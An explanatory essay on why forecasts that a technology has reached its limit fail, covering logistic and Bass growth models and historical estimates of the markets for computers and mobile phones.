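# Forecasts that a technology would soon reach its limit: why they fail, and how to judge when a trend will saturate

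## What a saturation forecast claims, and the growth curves behind it

A saturation forecast predicts that a growing quantity will soon near a ceiling, a level it cannot pass. The best-known example is the saying that the world needs about five computers, which popular accounts credit, on doubtful evidence, to Thomas J. Watson of IBM. Battelle (2011), in *Maybe There Really Will Only Be Five Computers…*, observes that hundreds of articles and books have used the line to show how badly even the richest of men can misjudge things. He then partly defends it, arguing that the world may end up with about five if a "computer" means one of the vast shared networks of machines from which a few companies rent out computing over the internet. Whether the saying is absurd or arguable depends on what counts as a computer, so a ceiling means little until the forecaster names the quantity.

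### Units, performance and timing

People who forecast a limit often treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is how many machines people will eventually buy, or how many people will eventually use them. Evidence for this comes from the number of potential buyers, what they need and what they can pay. The second is how fast, small or efficient the technology can become, which depends more on physics and engineering than on customers. The third is the year in which growth will slow.

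The five-computers saying is only about the number of machines, and it gives no date. A person could believe it while expecting computers to become a million times faster. They might even believe it because they expected great speed, since a few very fast machines could do all the calculation anyone then wanted.

Part of the confusion arises because forecasters draw the same curve for different quantities. O'Reilly's *6.3 Growth Models*, from a textbook on technology forecasting, describes S-shaped growth both in a technology's capabilities and in a product's market penetration. In the model of *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a single variable can stand for performance, production volume or demand.

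Quantities described by the same formula can grow at very different rates. In *Keynote Transcript*, Gordon Moore (2003), a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, said that the chip industry's revenue had grown about 14% a year over 35 years, while the number of transistors shipped had grown about 80% a year. He also said that processor performance had grown about 50% a year since 1971. Anyone who predicted in those years that "chips" would level off needed to specify whether they meant revenue, transistors shipped or performance.

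One ceiling can also depend on another. The average price of a transistor fell from about a dollar to a fifth of a millionth of a dollar over the same period, and Moore attributed part of the industry's growth to demand that kept rising as prices fell. Counting the buyers at today's price is therefore a poor way to estimate the ceiling for a product that is rapidly getting cheaper.

The Open University's *1.7 Innovation and the S-curve* plots performance against effort, which may be measured in time, money or other resources. If spending rises every year, performance can improve steadily from year to year even though each additional unit of effort adds less. The limit is also specific to a particular technology. *Toward a new AI winter?* allows that a plateau may end when progress in related technologies starts a new period of growth, so even a correct limit for one design may not limit how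 well the job can eventually be done.

The date in a saturation forecast usually depends on an assumed ceiling. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) presents four growth curves, each with a different final market, because the eventual worldwide demand for accelerators was unknown. If the accelerators of 2014 made up 60% of potential demand, suppliers would have met 95% of it by 2046, but a different starting percentage would give a different date.

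### Exponential growth and the logistic curve

If y is the level of the quantity at time t, then dy/dt is the amount gained per unit of time, and the relative growth rate, g, is dy/dt divided by y. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (Elitzur, 2022) starts from the equation dy/dt = g·y and sorts kinds of growth by how g behaves.

Growth is exponential when g stays constant at some value k. The quantity then gains the same percentage in each equal period, and its level at time t is y(0)·e^(kt), where y(0) is the starting level and e is about 2.718. It doubles in a time of about 0.69/k, however large it already is. With k = 0.4 a year, the doubling time is 1.7 years and the compounded growth over a full year is 49%. This doubling time is close to Moore's figure for processor performance, which was about 20 months. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic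 vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples.

An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts in much the same way. By the formal definition that Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give, it always rises, stays between zero and a ceiling L, and has a single moment at which it climbs fastest. That moment is the inflection point. Before it the quantity gains more in each year than in the last, and after it less. Saturation is the slowing of growth as y nears L. (Some writers call the ceiling the asymptote or the carrying capacity, and biologists often write it K.)

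The most familiar S-curve is the logistic curve, whose relative growth rate falls in a straight line as the level rises:

dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L)

The product k·y gives exponential growth, as before. It represents the ways existing units lead to more units, such as owners recommending a product to their friends. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. When y is tiny, the bracket is almost 1 and the relative growth rate is almost k. When y is half the ceiling, the bracket is one half, and when y reaches the ceiling, the bracket is zero and growth stops. Elitzur gives the example of apple seeds on an empty island. The trees multiply at a rate that depends on climate and soil until they begin to crowd one another, and from then on the population hinders its own growth.

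The solution comes most easily from the ratio of what the quantity has reached to what remains, y/(L − y). As *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) points out, this ratio grows exponentially from beginning to end, even while y itself flattens. Its relative growth rate works out at exactly k. The ratio equals 1 at half the ceiling, so if t₀ is the time at which y = L/2, the ratio at any time t is e^(k(t − t₀)). Rearranging for y gives

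y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here L sets the height of the curve, k its steepness and t₀ its position in time. A logistic curve has its inflection point at t₀, where y is half of L. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 is negligible, and y grows exponentially. Long after t₀, that term is close to zero and y settles just under L. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, treats L as the upper limit to technological progress and lists the logistic and the asymmetric Gompertz curve as the two S-curves that technology forecasters use most.

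The table shows a logistic curve that starts at 1, with k = 0.4 a year and L = 100. The last column shows an exponential curve with the same starting level and k.

| Level (% of ceiling) | Years since the start | Relative growth rate, per year | Pace of growth, units per year | Pure exponential at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.396 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 11 |
| 50 | 11.5 | 0.20 | 10 | 99 |
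| 90 | 17.0 | 0.04 | 3.6 | 891 |
| 99 | 23.0 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 9,801 |

At 1% of the ceiling, the logistic curve's relative growth rate is 0.396 a year, against 0.4 for the exponential. Almost no sales figures or speed records are exact enough to show that difference, so early data do not reveal the ceiling. Six years later, the logistic curve has reached 10% of the ceiling and the exponential 11%.

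At 50% the relative growth rate has fallen to 0.20, half its initial value, but the quantity is growing fastest in absolute terms, at ten units a year. An industry can therefore have its largest annual increase just as it passes its inflection point. The bend is visible earlier on a logarithmic chart, because the relative growth rate has been falling all along. Two people may disagree about whether growth "has slowed" because one is looking at relative growth and the other at absolute growth.

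A real technology need not follow this formula. On a Gompertz curve, yearly gains peak at about 37% of the ceiling, so a forecaster who doubles the level at that peak to get L would set the ceiling too low. Elitzur also describes growth that slows without a ceiling. One example is a quantity whose relative growth rate is 0.4/(1 + y/50), where y is its current level. When it reaches 50, it grows at 0.20 a year and adds ten units a year, exactly like the logistic curve in the table. After that, the logistic curve's yearly gains shrink towards zero, while this quantity's yearly gains rise towards 20 units and its total grows without limit. A halved growth rate is therefore good evidence that growth is slowing, but much weaker evidence of a ceiling. Tankwa (2026) values S-curves as summaries and benchmarks, but warns that careless users make noisy and politically contested processes look inevitable.

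### Why "every exponential ends" gives no date

People often respond to charts of fast growth by saying that "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids." Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) argues against this response but accepts that the slogan is true. Simple arithmetic supports it. A product that starts with one unit and grows exponentially at 0.4 a year reaches eight billion units, roughly one for every person alive, in 57 years. If each person wanted ten, that growth could continue for less than six more years.

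Moore, who called his 2003 talk *No Exponential is Forever*, made the same kind of argument about money. He had once plotted his industry's revenue against world economic output, and the projected lines crossed in 2017. Since an industry cannot be larger than the economy that contains it, he concluded that the industry's growth had to slow.

Such reasoning establishes an outer bound, and the ceiling may lie anywhere beneath it. On a logistic curve that starts at one unit with a growth rate k of 0.4 per year, the inflection point comes after three and a half years if the ceiling L is five units, after 39 years if it is five million, and after 57 if it is eight billion. All three curves fit the rule that exponentials end, so the rule alone can't date the inflection point. But because the date changes slowly with the ceiling, a forecaster who knows k and has independent grounds for placing L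 within a factor of ten can place the inflection point within about six years. At a tenth of that growth rate, the margin is nearly 60 years.

The best-known statement of the general truth is the economist Herbert Stein's, "If something cannot go on forever, it will stop." Stein (1997) explained that he was answering people who think that stopping such a trend requires action, perhaps immediately, and he gave no timetable. Wolf (2024), in *The tree of debt must stop growing*, notes that Stein published the line in June 1989 about the American trade and budget deficits, which have still not stopped. Stein's law is consistent with that 35-year delay, so it cannot be used to predict when a trend will stop.

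Writers nevertheless move from saying that growth will eventually end to saying that it will end soon. *exponential ai takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins its summary by observing that everything resembling exponential growth eventually runs into limits. The next sentence says that AI will reach its limits "quite soon". That claim needs separate evidence about computing power, data and the other constraints the post lists, because the general observation doesn't show when growth will end.

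People disagree about whether a forecaster should draw the end of the curve. In *all exponentials are eventually s curves*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, the original poster argues that a growth model with no end is incomplete, and that charts that rise forever lead people to make foolish financial and personal decisions. Critics reply that guessing the end can do more harm than leaving it out. One critic says an S-curve has "the wrong shape in every way that matters" if it places the present at the halfway point when the quantity is really at 1% of its ceiling.

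Another participant compares assuming exponential growth to assuming constant gravity when calculating a baseball's path, which works inside a stadium but fails for a rocket. That seems the right way to frame the choice. But a forecaster who leaves out the ceiling still needs some reason to think that growth will stay well below it throughout the forecast period, and people usually disagree about how far away the ceiling is.

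### Two opposite errors

Suppose a technology follows the curve in the table, and two forecasters make predictions at the start, when both see a level of 1 and growth of about 0.4 a year. One sets the ceiling at 2 and expects saturation almost immediately. The other extends the trend with no ceiling. After ten years the true level is 36, compared with forecasts of 2 and 55, so extending the trend has worked much better. After twenty years the true level is 97. The low-ceiling forecast is still 2, about 48 times too low, and the extended trend has reached 2,981, about 31 times too high.

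The first forecaster set a ceiling too low, and a firm or ministry that relied on the figure would have built too little. The second extended a trend too far, and anyone who relied on that forecast would have paid for capacity that nobody used. Well-informed people have made both errors on a large scale. Early estimates of the market for computers and mobile phones put the ceiling too low, as did many official forecasts for solar power and some of the physical limits that engineers announced for chips. Forecasters of aircraft speed and nuclear power extended trends that then stopped.

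## Computers: the estimates of two, three and five machines

### Who said what

People usually attribute the sentence "I think there is a world market for maybe five computers" to Thomas J. Watson Sr., who ran IBM, and date it to 1943. Nobody has found it in a document from that year. Watson's biographer Kevin Maney searched for it and found no speech, paper or contemporary article that contained it. The IEEE Computer Society's short biography *Thomas J. Watson, Sr* calls it "probably apocryphal".

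One of the first printed versions is from 1965, when the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that in the early 1950s Watson had put American demand at five machines at most. A San Diego newspaper columnist writing in 1985 dated the remark to 1958, and a 1986 message on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, dated it to 1943. Because these dates differ by up to fifteen years, the saying is poor evidence of what anyone believed during the war. Watson did speak about computers at IBM's shareholders' meeting on 29 April 1952. According to *From The Archives* (2011), he said the company had become convinced a year earlier that it could create an advanced computer for the Defense Department and the defence industries.

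The number five does appear in a speech by his son, Thomas J. Watson Jr., who was then IBM's president. He told stockholders on 28 April 1953 that IBM had taken a paper plan of the IBM 701, its first production computer for scientific work, to about 20 firms that it thought could use the machine. IBM expected five orders and got 18, at a rent of $12,000 to $18,000 a month. The five was therefore the number of orders IBM expected for one model from one round of visits.

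Accounts of the orders differ slightly. In his memoirs, Watson Jr. gave 11 firm orders and 10 likely ones, while IBM, in its history of the 700 series, counts 10 customers by May 1952 and nearly 20 a few months later. IBM built 19 machines and installed the first at its own headquarters, which left 18 for customers.

The company also had a higher estimate than five. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, drawing on the same memoirs, reports that the two men who recommended the machine thought they could find customers for 30. Douglas W. Jones, a computer scientist at the University of Iowa, describes a meeting in January 1951 at which Watson Jr. discussed a proposal for up to 30.

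The estimate of three machines has better support, though it is second-hand. *Three digital computers* (Landau, 2008) transcribes part of a 1969 lecture in which Lord Bowden recalled visiting Douglas Hartree, a mathematical physicist at Cambridge and the leading British authority on calculating machines. Bowden had joined Ferranti in 1950, when the firm was finishing its first computer. Hartree told him that three machines then under construction, in Cambridge, Teddington and Manchester, could do all the calculations that Britain would ever need. Bowden was describing a conversation from about eighteen years earlier, and he got at least one detail wrong, because the Cambridge machine had been running since 1949. But he added that Hartree told the story against himself for the rest of his life, so Bowden is unlikely to have invented it.

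CSIRO's *Proceedings of Conference on Automatic Computing Machines* (1952), from Australia's national research organisation, records what Hartree himself said at a meeting in Sydney in August 1951 when asked how many high-speed automatic computers existed. He answered that there were about thirty, of which twenty were probably in the United States, and that only about twelve were complete. This is compatible with Bowden's story, because Hartree was describing the present and the three machines in the story were for Britain alone. But it means Hartree can't be cited as saying that three machines would be enough for the whole world.

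Howard Aiken designed the Harvard Mark I, a large electromechanical calculator that IBM built during the Second World War. In popular versions of the story, he says that two, six or a dozen computers would be enough for the United States or the world. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken did once say one or two would be enough, but he was talking about a special kind of use, not all of the country's needs. By 1952 Aiken was saying that people had "originally" thought half a dozen large machines in research laboratories would meet national requirements.

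The smallest number comes from Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist and director of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In 1946 he wrote that it was "very possible" that one machine would suffice for all the problems the whole country might put to it. The historian Jack Copeland quotes the sentence in a 2006 book on the wartime Colossus machines. According to *Early British Computers*, a history of the period, Darwin probably thought of the Automatic Computing Engine, which Alan Turing had designed for the laboratory, as a single machine serving the whole country. Darwin was also trying to get that machine built and spent much of 1946 asking other institutions for scarce electronics engineers, so he had a reason to stress how much one machine could do.

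People did expect the market for computers to be tiny, although the best-known quotation saying so is probably not genuine. Business Week reported in 1963 that in 1950 most people had thought eight or ten giant "electronic brains" would be enough for everyone.

### The arithmetic behind a small number

Bowden's account implies that Hartree estimated how many computers a country needed by dividing the total amount of calculation it required by the amount one machine could do.

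The calculations came from science and engineering. In Sydney, Hartree listed fields that needed numerical solutions to differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change. The list included vibrations in machines and circuits, chemical reactions, the flow of fluids, weather, and the structure of atoms and stars. People with the job title "computer" did such work with pencils and desk calculating machines.

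We assume that a human computer takes 30 seconds to carry out one operation and write down the result. EDSAC, the Cambridge machine, took 1.4 milliseconds to add two numbers, so it could do about 714 additions a second. The 701 averaged 14,000 operations a second on a typical problem, according to a May 1953 IBM press release reproduced by History of Information.

Those speeds overstate how much human work the machines could replace, because a computer spends many of its operations moving numbers around and counting repetitions, which a person does without writing anything down. We assume that only one machine operation in ten replaces a step of human work. Getting numbers in and out also took time. History of Computer Communications quotes an estimate that early computers typically spent nine-tenths of their time on punched cards and printing. The table gives results with and without that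 loss, for a machine that works the same hours as a person.

| | EDSAC | IBM 701 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 714 | 14,000 |
| Operations that replace human work, per second | 71 | 1,400 |
| Human computers matched, with no time lost | 2,100 | 42,000 |
| Human computers matched, with nine-tenths of the time lost | 210 | 4,200 |

Three machines like EDSAC would match about 640 full-time human computers in the worse case and 6,400 in the better one. Five 701s would match between 21,000 and 210,000. Anyone who thought Britain had a few hundred or a few thousand people doing scientific arithmetic would arrive at about Hartree's figure. The 30-second figure is a guess, but if the true figure was 10 seconds, three EDSACs would still match between 200 and 2,100 people.

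The division is sound if the amount of calculation stays the same. It also has the odd consequence that the 701, which was about twenty times as fast as EDSAC, should have cut the number of computers a country needed by a factor of twenty.

### What the calculation held fixed

The list contained only work that people were already paying humans to do. It left out much work that would be worth doing only at a lower price. An aircraft designer might check three wing shapes by hand and guess at the rest, but if each calculation cost a thousandth as much, he could check hundreds.

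Economists measure this response as the price elasticity of demand, here written ε, which is roughly the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that the amount of calculation customers want is proportional to the price of one operation raised to the power −ε. If a machine rents for R a month and carries out s operations in that time, one operation costs R/s. Dividing the amount of calculation wanted by s gives the number of machines:

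number of machines ∝ s^(ε − 1) · R^(−ε)

In the small-number argument, ε is zero. The rent then drops out of the formula, and a machine ten times as fast cuts the number needed to a tenth. If ε is 1, customers want ten times as much calculation and the number of machines doesn't change. If ε is above 1, faster machines increase the number needed. At 1.5, for example, customers want about 32 times as much calculation, and the number of machines roughly triples. The great speed of the new machines was therefore a reason to expect a tiny market only if demand responded weakly to price.

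IBM's first customers were a misleading guide to how price affects demand for computers. When the 701 turned out to cost more to make than planned, IBM doubled the rent, and to Watson Jr.'s amazement the customers paid it. They were mostly aircraft companies, weapons laboratories and government agencies, which presumably had urgent work and no other way to get it done. A forecaster who studied only them would have concluded that price hardly mattered and that a cheaper machine would find few extra buyers.

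IBM then brought out a cheaper machine, the 650, which rented for less than $4,000 a month. According to the Computer History Museum's *IBM Catches Up*, IBM originally forecast 50 machines. It produced nearly 2,000, about 40 times as many. The 650 rented for at most a third as much as the 701, and IBM made about a hundred times as many of them. If price alone explained the difference, ε would have to be above 3. It was almost certainly lower, because the 650 also differed from the 701 in other ways and sold to different customers, many of them firms that already used punched cards and did not want to jump straight to a giant machine.

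Computers' capabilities changed as well as their prices. The 704 cost about $2 million and still had 123 customers, because it could do more than its predecessor, the 701.

The calculation also assumed that the supply of mathematicians would limit the number of computers, because each early machine needed a team of them to set up its problems. Aiken was so worried about the shortage that he started a degree course at Harvard. But the work was already getting easier. The EDSAC group let users write instructions with meaningful letters, and kept a library of ready-made routines on paper tape for standard tasks such as finding a square root. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Allan Jones, 2004) examines a radio talk in which Hartree described this practice. Hartree told the Sydney meeting that with such routines a simple differential equation might take only a few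 hours to set up.

Computers also became smaller. EDSAC filled a large room with about 3,000 valves, the glass tubes that switched its circuits. By the end of the 1950s, IBM was selling the 7090, which used transistors instead.

### The uses that nobody counted

The largest omission from the list was office work. The arithmetic in a company's payroll or accounts is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. The designers of early computers knew this. Sir John Madsen, who opened the Sydney conference at which Hartree was guest of honour, said that large business houses did so many simple calculations that these had become an important part of their work.

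They left this work out because other machines were already doing it. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Howard Hathaway Aiken*, Aiken noted in his 1937 proposal for the Mark I that offices all over the world used IBM's punched-card equipment for accounts every day, and then turned to the different needs of science. When IBM agreed to build his machine, Harvard confirmed that it would make no commercial use of it. The elder Watson also saw punched-card machines and giant computers as belonging to separate realms, his son wrote.

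According to Grace's Guide, an online history of British industry, Turing foresaw clerical uses for computers in his 1945 report on the Automatic Computing Engine, but expected them to need too much input and output. This was a serious objection for the machines of the time. A payroll program reads a card for each employee, does a few sums and prints a line. If reading cards and printing take nine-tenths of the time, even an infinitely fast calculating unit shortens the job by only a tenth.

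However, the obstacle was in the equipment around the calculator, which engineers could improve. J. Lyons, a British catering company, had given £2,500 towards EDSAC and then built its own version, LEO, for its offices. LEO was doing regular clerical jobs by November 1951, three months after the Sydney conference. With a new input and output system, it was running a full business service by the end of 1953. IBM followed with the 702, which Bank of America used for its accounts, and the 305 RAMAC, the first computer with a hard disk. The disk replaced files of punched cards.

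Other uses had no counterpart in hand calculation, because the answers were useful only if they came immediately. A list of the work done by human computers in 1950 would therefore not have included them. From 1952 IBM worked on SAGE, an air-defence system whose computers received radar reports over telephone lines and helped direct fighter aircraft. In 1958 an IBM 704 computer tracked Vanguard, an early American satellite.

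In *Computer Science*, his inaugural lecture as a professor at Swansea, Cooper (1968) estimated that there were about 20 computers in 1950, 10,000 in 1960 and 70,000 in 1968. The 1950 figure is uncertain, since Hartree knew of only about twelve completed machines in 1951, but the growth was clearly large. The number grew by about 86% a year from 1950 to 1960, doubling every 13 months, and by about 28% a year from 1960 to 1968.

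That slowdown could have led to another low estimate of the ceiling. A logistic curve through Cooper's three figures levels off at about 73,000 computers, only 4% more than existed in 1968. Starting from 12 machines instead of 20 barely changes the result. Yet the average number of computers added each year had risen from about 1,000 in the 1950s to 7,500 in the 1960s, and far smaller and cheaper machines were still to come. Neither the curve nor Hartree's arithmetic could account for buyers who did not yet exist. Models of how a product spreads have the same problem because they too need the eventual number of buyers.

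### Whether the estimates were right for their time

Some writers defend the small numbers as sensible at the time. Gordon Bell, a computer designer, observed that if Watson had really predicted in 1943 that there was a market for five machines, he would have been right for about ten years. This is roughly fair if "market" means machines sold. If it means machines in existence, Hartree's dozen shows that the world had passed five by August 1951.

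The defence is strongest for large scientific computers. IBM's staff guessed thirty for the 701, and the company made 19. They expected five orders from their visits and got 18. Both estimates were wrong by less than a factor of four, one too high and the other too low, for a product that hardly anyone had bought before. Aiken's "one or two" may also have been reasonable for the special use he had in mind, and Cohen concludes that the remark was less mistaken than it looks.

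That argument fails for the 650, which was also a machine of its day, with valves for its logic and a magnetic drum for its memory. IBM had more information about computer customers than almost anyone, yet its forecast was too low by a factor of 40. Later inventions such as the microchip can't explain that error, because customers wanted the machine as it was. IBM had misjudged how many firms had work for it at that rent.

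Another problem with Hartree's estimate is the word "ever". If Bowden remembered it correctly, Hartree meant that three machines would be enough for all future calculations as well as the problems of 1951. His arithmetic could support a statement about the next few years, but to extend it indefinitely he needed to know what people would calculate once calculation was cheap. He could not infer that from the existing workload.

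The early estimates were wrong even if we count a cloud company's whole network as one computer, as Battelle does in partly defending the five-computers saying. They were low because people thought there was little to calculate, whereas cloud companies run huge shared systems because there is so much. A valve manufacturer who had planned for five machines in 1950 would have built far too small a factory. Darwin was the closest, since he imagined a central machine that people all over the country would share, but he was wrong about how much work they would send it.

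## Mobile phones: estimating the final number of users

### The forecast of 900,000

According to a popular story, the American telephone company AT&T asked the consultants McKinsey in the early 1980s how many mobile phones there would be in 2000. McKinsey answered about 900,000, so AT&T gave up on the business and later had to pay billions to get back into it.

The earliest known version appeared on 17 August 1993, the day after AT&T announced it would buy McCaw Cellular, the largest American mobile operator. The Los Angeles Times reported in *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* that "a consultant's study" predicting 900,000 subscribers nationwide had apparently persuaded AT&T's executives to play down the technology. The newspaper did not name the consultant.

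Later writers disagree about who made the forecast and when. Sheth and Sisodia, two marketing professors writing in the mid-1990s, credited it to AT&T's Bell Labs. According to *McCaw/AT&T History*, a company history, Craig McCaw found the figure in 1981 in a document that AT&T had filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). *The Development of Cellular Phones*, an encyclopedia article, credits AT&T and dates the forecast to 1983. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* credits McKinsey and dates it to 1980.

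All five of these accounts are about the United States. In another version, which writers usually trace to an October 1999 article in The Economist, McKinsey was estimating the world market. The newsletter So What? repeats that version in *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*. None of these accounts gives the report's title or quotes a page from it, and no copy seems to be public. The figure was probably a real American forecast that circulated inside AT&T, but the evidence that McKinsey produced it is weak.

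The forecast was far too low on either reading. The FCC counted 109 million American mobile users in 2000, about 120 times the forecast. The UN's International Telecommunication Union counted roughly 740 million subscriptions worldwide, about 820 times the forecast. The United States had already passed a million subscribers in 1987.

A forecast by Motorola, which made most of the equipment for car phones, is better documented. Time reproduced it from the November 1980 issue of Electronic Business. Motorola expected 207,399 phones in ten large American markets by 2000, though it is unclear whether this meant users or sales. Time compared this number with the 109 million users in the whole country, which exaggerates the error. If the ten markets had a fifth of the country's users, Motorola's figure was about 100 times too low, much like the one in the McKinsey story.

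The forecast also may not be why AT&T lost its mobile business. Gregson (2001), in *Breaking Ma Bell*, calls the matter "urban legend" and gives three competing explanations. AT&T may have believed the low forecasts, given up its licences for strategic reasons, or assumed that the government wouldn't let it keep them. A government lawyer in the antitrust case recalled that the settlement did not mention cellular service. When a reporter asked who would get it, AT&T's executives conferred and chose the regional telephone companies that AT&T was about to give up.

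McCaw drew the opposite conclusion from the same number. Licences then cost about $4.50 per resident of the area they covered, and he used AT&T's data to persuade bankers that the licences were worth far more. In 1989 he paid $350 per resident for another operator's licences.

### Assumptions that give such a small number

Nobody has published the calculation behind the 900,000, but a similar figure is easy to reach. About 100 million Americans had jobs in 1980. Suppose that half of them lived where there would be a mobile network, that 6% of those spent much of the working day in a car, and that 30% of these drivers had an employer willing to pay for a phone. That makes 900,000 users. The three percentages are invented, but all would have seemed plausible at the time.

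Car phones in the early 1970s suited a few business drivers. According to *Hold The Phone* in Invention & Technology, they cost over $1,000, with fees that could exceed $100 a month, and needed a 40-pound transceiver in the boot. When Motorola showed reporters a hand-held phone in 1973, even the phone's inventors did not expect many consumers to want one.

Past subscriber numbers were misleading too, because they reflected a shortage of radio channels and gave little indication of how many people wanted a phone. According to American Heritage's *The Cell-Phone Revolution* (2025), most of the older car-phone systems could serve no more than about 250 customers, because each conversation occupied a channel across a whole city. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, writes that New Yorkers could wait many years for a connection. Cellular systems divided a city into small areas and reused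 the same channels in each, which Davis says made room for a thousand times as many customers.

By 2000 none of the three assumptions held. Networks covered nearly everyone, which doubled the number of potential users. Potential buyers included all 281 million people instead of only 100 million workers, which multiplied the number by another 2.8. And about 39 in every 100 people had a phone, about 22 times the 1.8 in every 100 covered workers assumed in the calculation. Multiplied together, these three factors account for the whole 120-fold error.

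The largest factor, the share of people who wanted a phone, depended on the product. Sheth and Sisodia report that a hand-held phone cost about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and that the cheapest cost under $100 a decade later. The weight of a typical phone fell by more than half between 1992 and 1994. Business users bought 71% of the phones sold in 1988, but by 1994 people buying for personal use slightly outnumbered them. As with computers, falling prices brought in customers whom the forecasts had not included.

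Forecasts for the first few months were much more accurate. Davis cites a survey of 27 new cellular systems. After six months, these systems had on average 14% more subscribers than their operators had forecast. The standard model of how products spread helps explain how an operator could be nearly right about early sales while the industry was badly wrong about how many people would eventually buy.

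### The Bass model

Frank Bass, an American marketing professor, published the model in 1969. It describes first purchases only and has three parameters. The market potential, m, is the final number of adopters. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the chance per year that a person who hasn't yet bought the product will do so without being influenced by earlier buyers. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that chance rises as more people adopt. If N people have bought so far, the number of new buyers per year is

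dN/dt = (p + q·N/m)·(m − N)

The second bracket is the number of people who have still to buy, and the first is the chance per year that each of them does. With p set to zero, this is the logistic equation, in which q is the growth rate k and m is the ceiling L. Multiplying out the brackets gives

dN/dt = p·m + (q − p)·N − (q/m)·N²

While N is small, the last term is negligible, so early sales depend on the product p·m and the difference q − p, but hardly on m separately.

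One hypothetical product has a market potential, m, of 10 million, with p = 0.002 and q = 0.4. A second has a market potential of 20 million, with p = 0.001 and q = 0.399. For both, p·m is 20,000 and q − p is 0.398. The table gives first purchases in each year, calculated from the number of adopters at the end of the previous year.

| Year | Sales if m is 10 million | Sales if m is 20 million |
|---|---|---|
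| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 39,000 | 39,000 |
| 5 | 75,400 | 75,900 |
| 8 | 196,300 | 202,400 |
| 10 | 354,400 | 380,200 |
| 16 | 1,009,800 | 1,690,600 |

In year 5 the two products' sales differ by less than 1%, and in year 10 by 7%. Ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide gaps this small. By year 16 the first product's sales have reached their peak, while the second's are two-thirds higher and still growing.

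This works only because the second product has half the p of the first. A forecaster who knew p from another source could calculate m from first-year sales, since they are proportional to m for a given p. But a forecaster with only the sales figures cannot tell a large market with a low p from a small market with a high p.

### What happens when forecasters estimate m from sales

Bass tested his model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. But he used historical series, and a forecaster has less data to work with. Heeler and Hustad (1980) and Srinivasan and Mason (1986) found that the model's estimates became stable only once the data included the peak in annual sales.

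That is late for most products. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) collected 213 published applications of such models and found average values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. At those values, sales peak about six years after launch, when 46% of the eventual buyers have already bought. In a 1990 review with Mahajan and Muller, Bass himself accepted that by the time there are enough data for a reliable estimate, it is too late to use it for forecasting.

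Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, measured the errors in these estimates. They had noticed that published estimates of m, the final number of adopters, were often close to the number who had already adopted when the data ended. If the estimates were accurate, this would mean that researchers had, by chance, repeatedly studied products just as their markets filled up.

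They first fitted the Bass model repeatedly to data on twelve real innovations, adding later observations each time. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling, m, rose by about 5%, while the estimate of p rose by about 15% and that of q fell by about 10%. If that pattern continued while the number of adopters doubled, the estimated ceiling would rise by about 40%.

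Real markets can grow as products improve, so the estimates of m might have risen because m itself rose. To check this, Van den Bulte and Lilien generated artificial sales from the Bass model with a fixed m and added random noise. The estimates still drifted by about as much as they had with real data. In conditions typical of marketing studies, the fitted m and p could each be 20% too low and q 30% too high. The bias depended on the amount of noise, the number of observations and how far adoption still was from the ceiling. They concluded that the data contained too little information to separate the three parameters.

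The cause may vary by product. Bemmaor and Lee (2002) showed that the estimates can also drift, sometimes in the opposite direction, because potential buyers differ in ways that the Bass model leaves out. Still, the artificial data show that the estimate of m can be too low even when the model is exactly right.

A bias of 20% is far smaller than the 120-fold error in the mobile phone forecast. That forecast could not have come from fitting a curve to sales, because there were none yet. But forecasts stayed too low even after forecasters had years of sales to work from. The United States already had 7.5 million subscribers in 1991, according to Arthur D. Little (1992), a consulting firm. RCR Wireless, a trade newspaper, later reported that projections from 1993 put the number of American subscribers at about 36 million by the end of 1997, when the actual number was 57 million. *#TBT* (Hill,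 2020) reports that on the industry's tenth anniversary in 1993, analysts joked about the early forecasts while publishing new ones that were also much too low.

A temporary slowdown could have made a low ceiling on the number of users look plausible. American subscriber numbers grew by an average of about 79% a year from 1985 to 1991, based on figures in The Christian Science Monitor's *1900s End as They Began*. Growth fell to 32% in 1992, according to Sheth and Sisodia, but rose to 46% in 1993.

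### Taking m from surveys or similar products

Defenders of the model reply that forecasters do not have to estimate m from sales. They can instead survey potential customers, run a trial, or look at how many people bought a similar product, and then use the early sales data only to estimate p and q. This avoids the statistical problem if the estimate of m is accurate.

AT&T had tried this before the first commercial network opened. From 1979 it ran a trial in Chicago with 2,000 real customers, partly to learn how many businesses of each kind would subscribe and how they would respond to price. Davis reports that the results led the industry to estimate market potential at 2% of the population. That was about 4.5 million people, five times the figure in the McKinsey story, but the US had more subscribers than that by 1991. The trial measured demand for car phones, so its customers could not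 have told AT&T how many people would want a phone that fit in a pocket.

A later AT&T survey came far closer than the 2%, probably because it described the future product instead of the existing one. In 1991 the company asked over 1,000 people about a very small phone that would work almost anywhere, and told them to assume that the service had been widely available for ten years. According to the result reproduced in Tech Insider's *AT&T survey of demand for wireless communications*, more than half of American households would be interested. About ten years later, the number of subscribers was approaching half the population. The match is loose, because the survey counted interested households, and the number of subscribers kept rising until there were more subscriptions than people.

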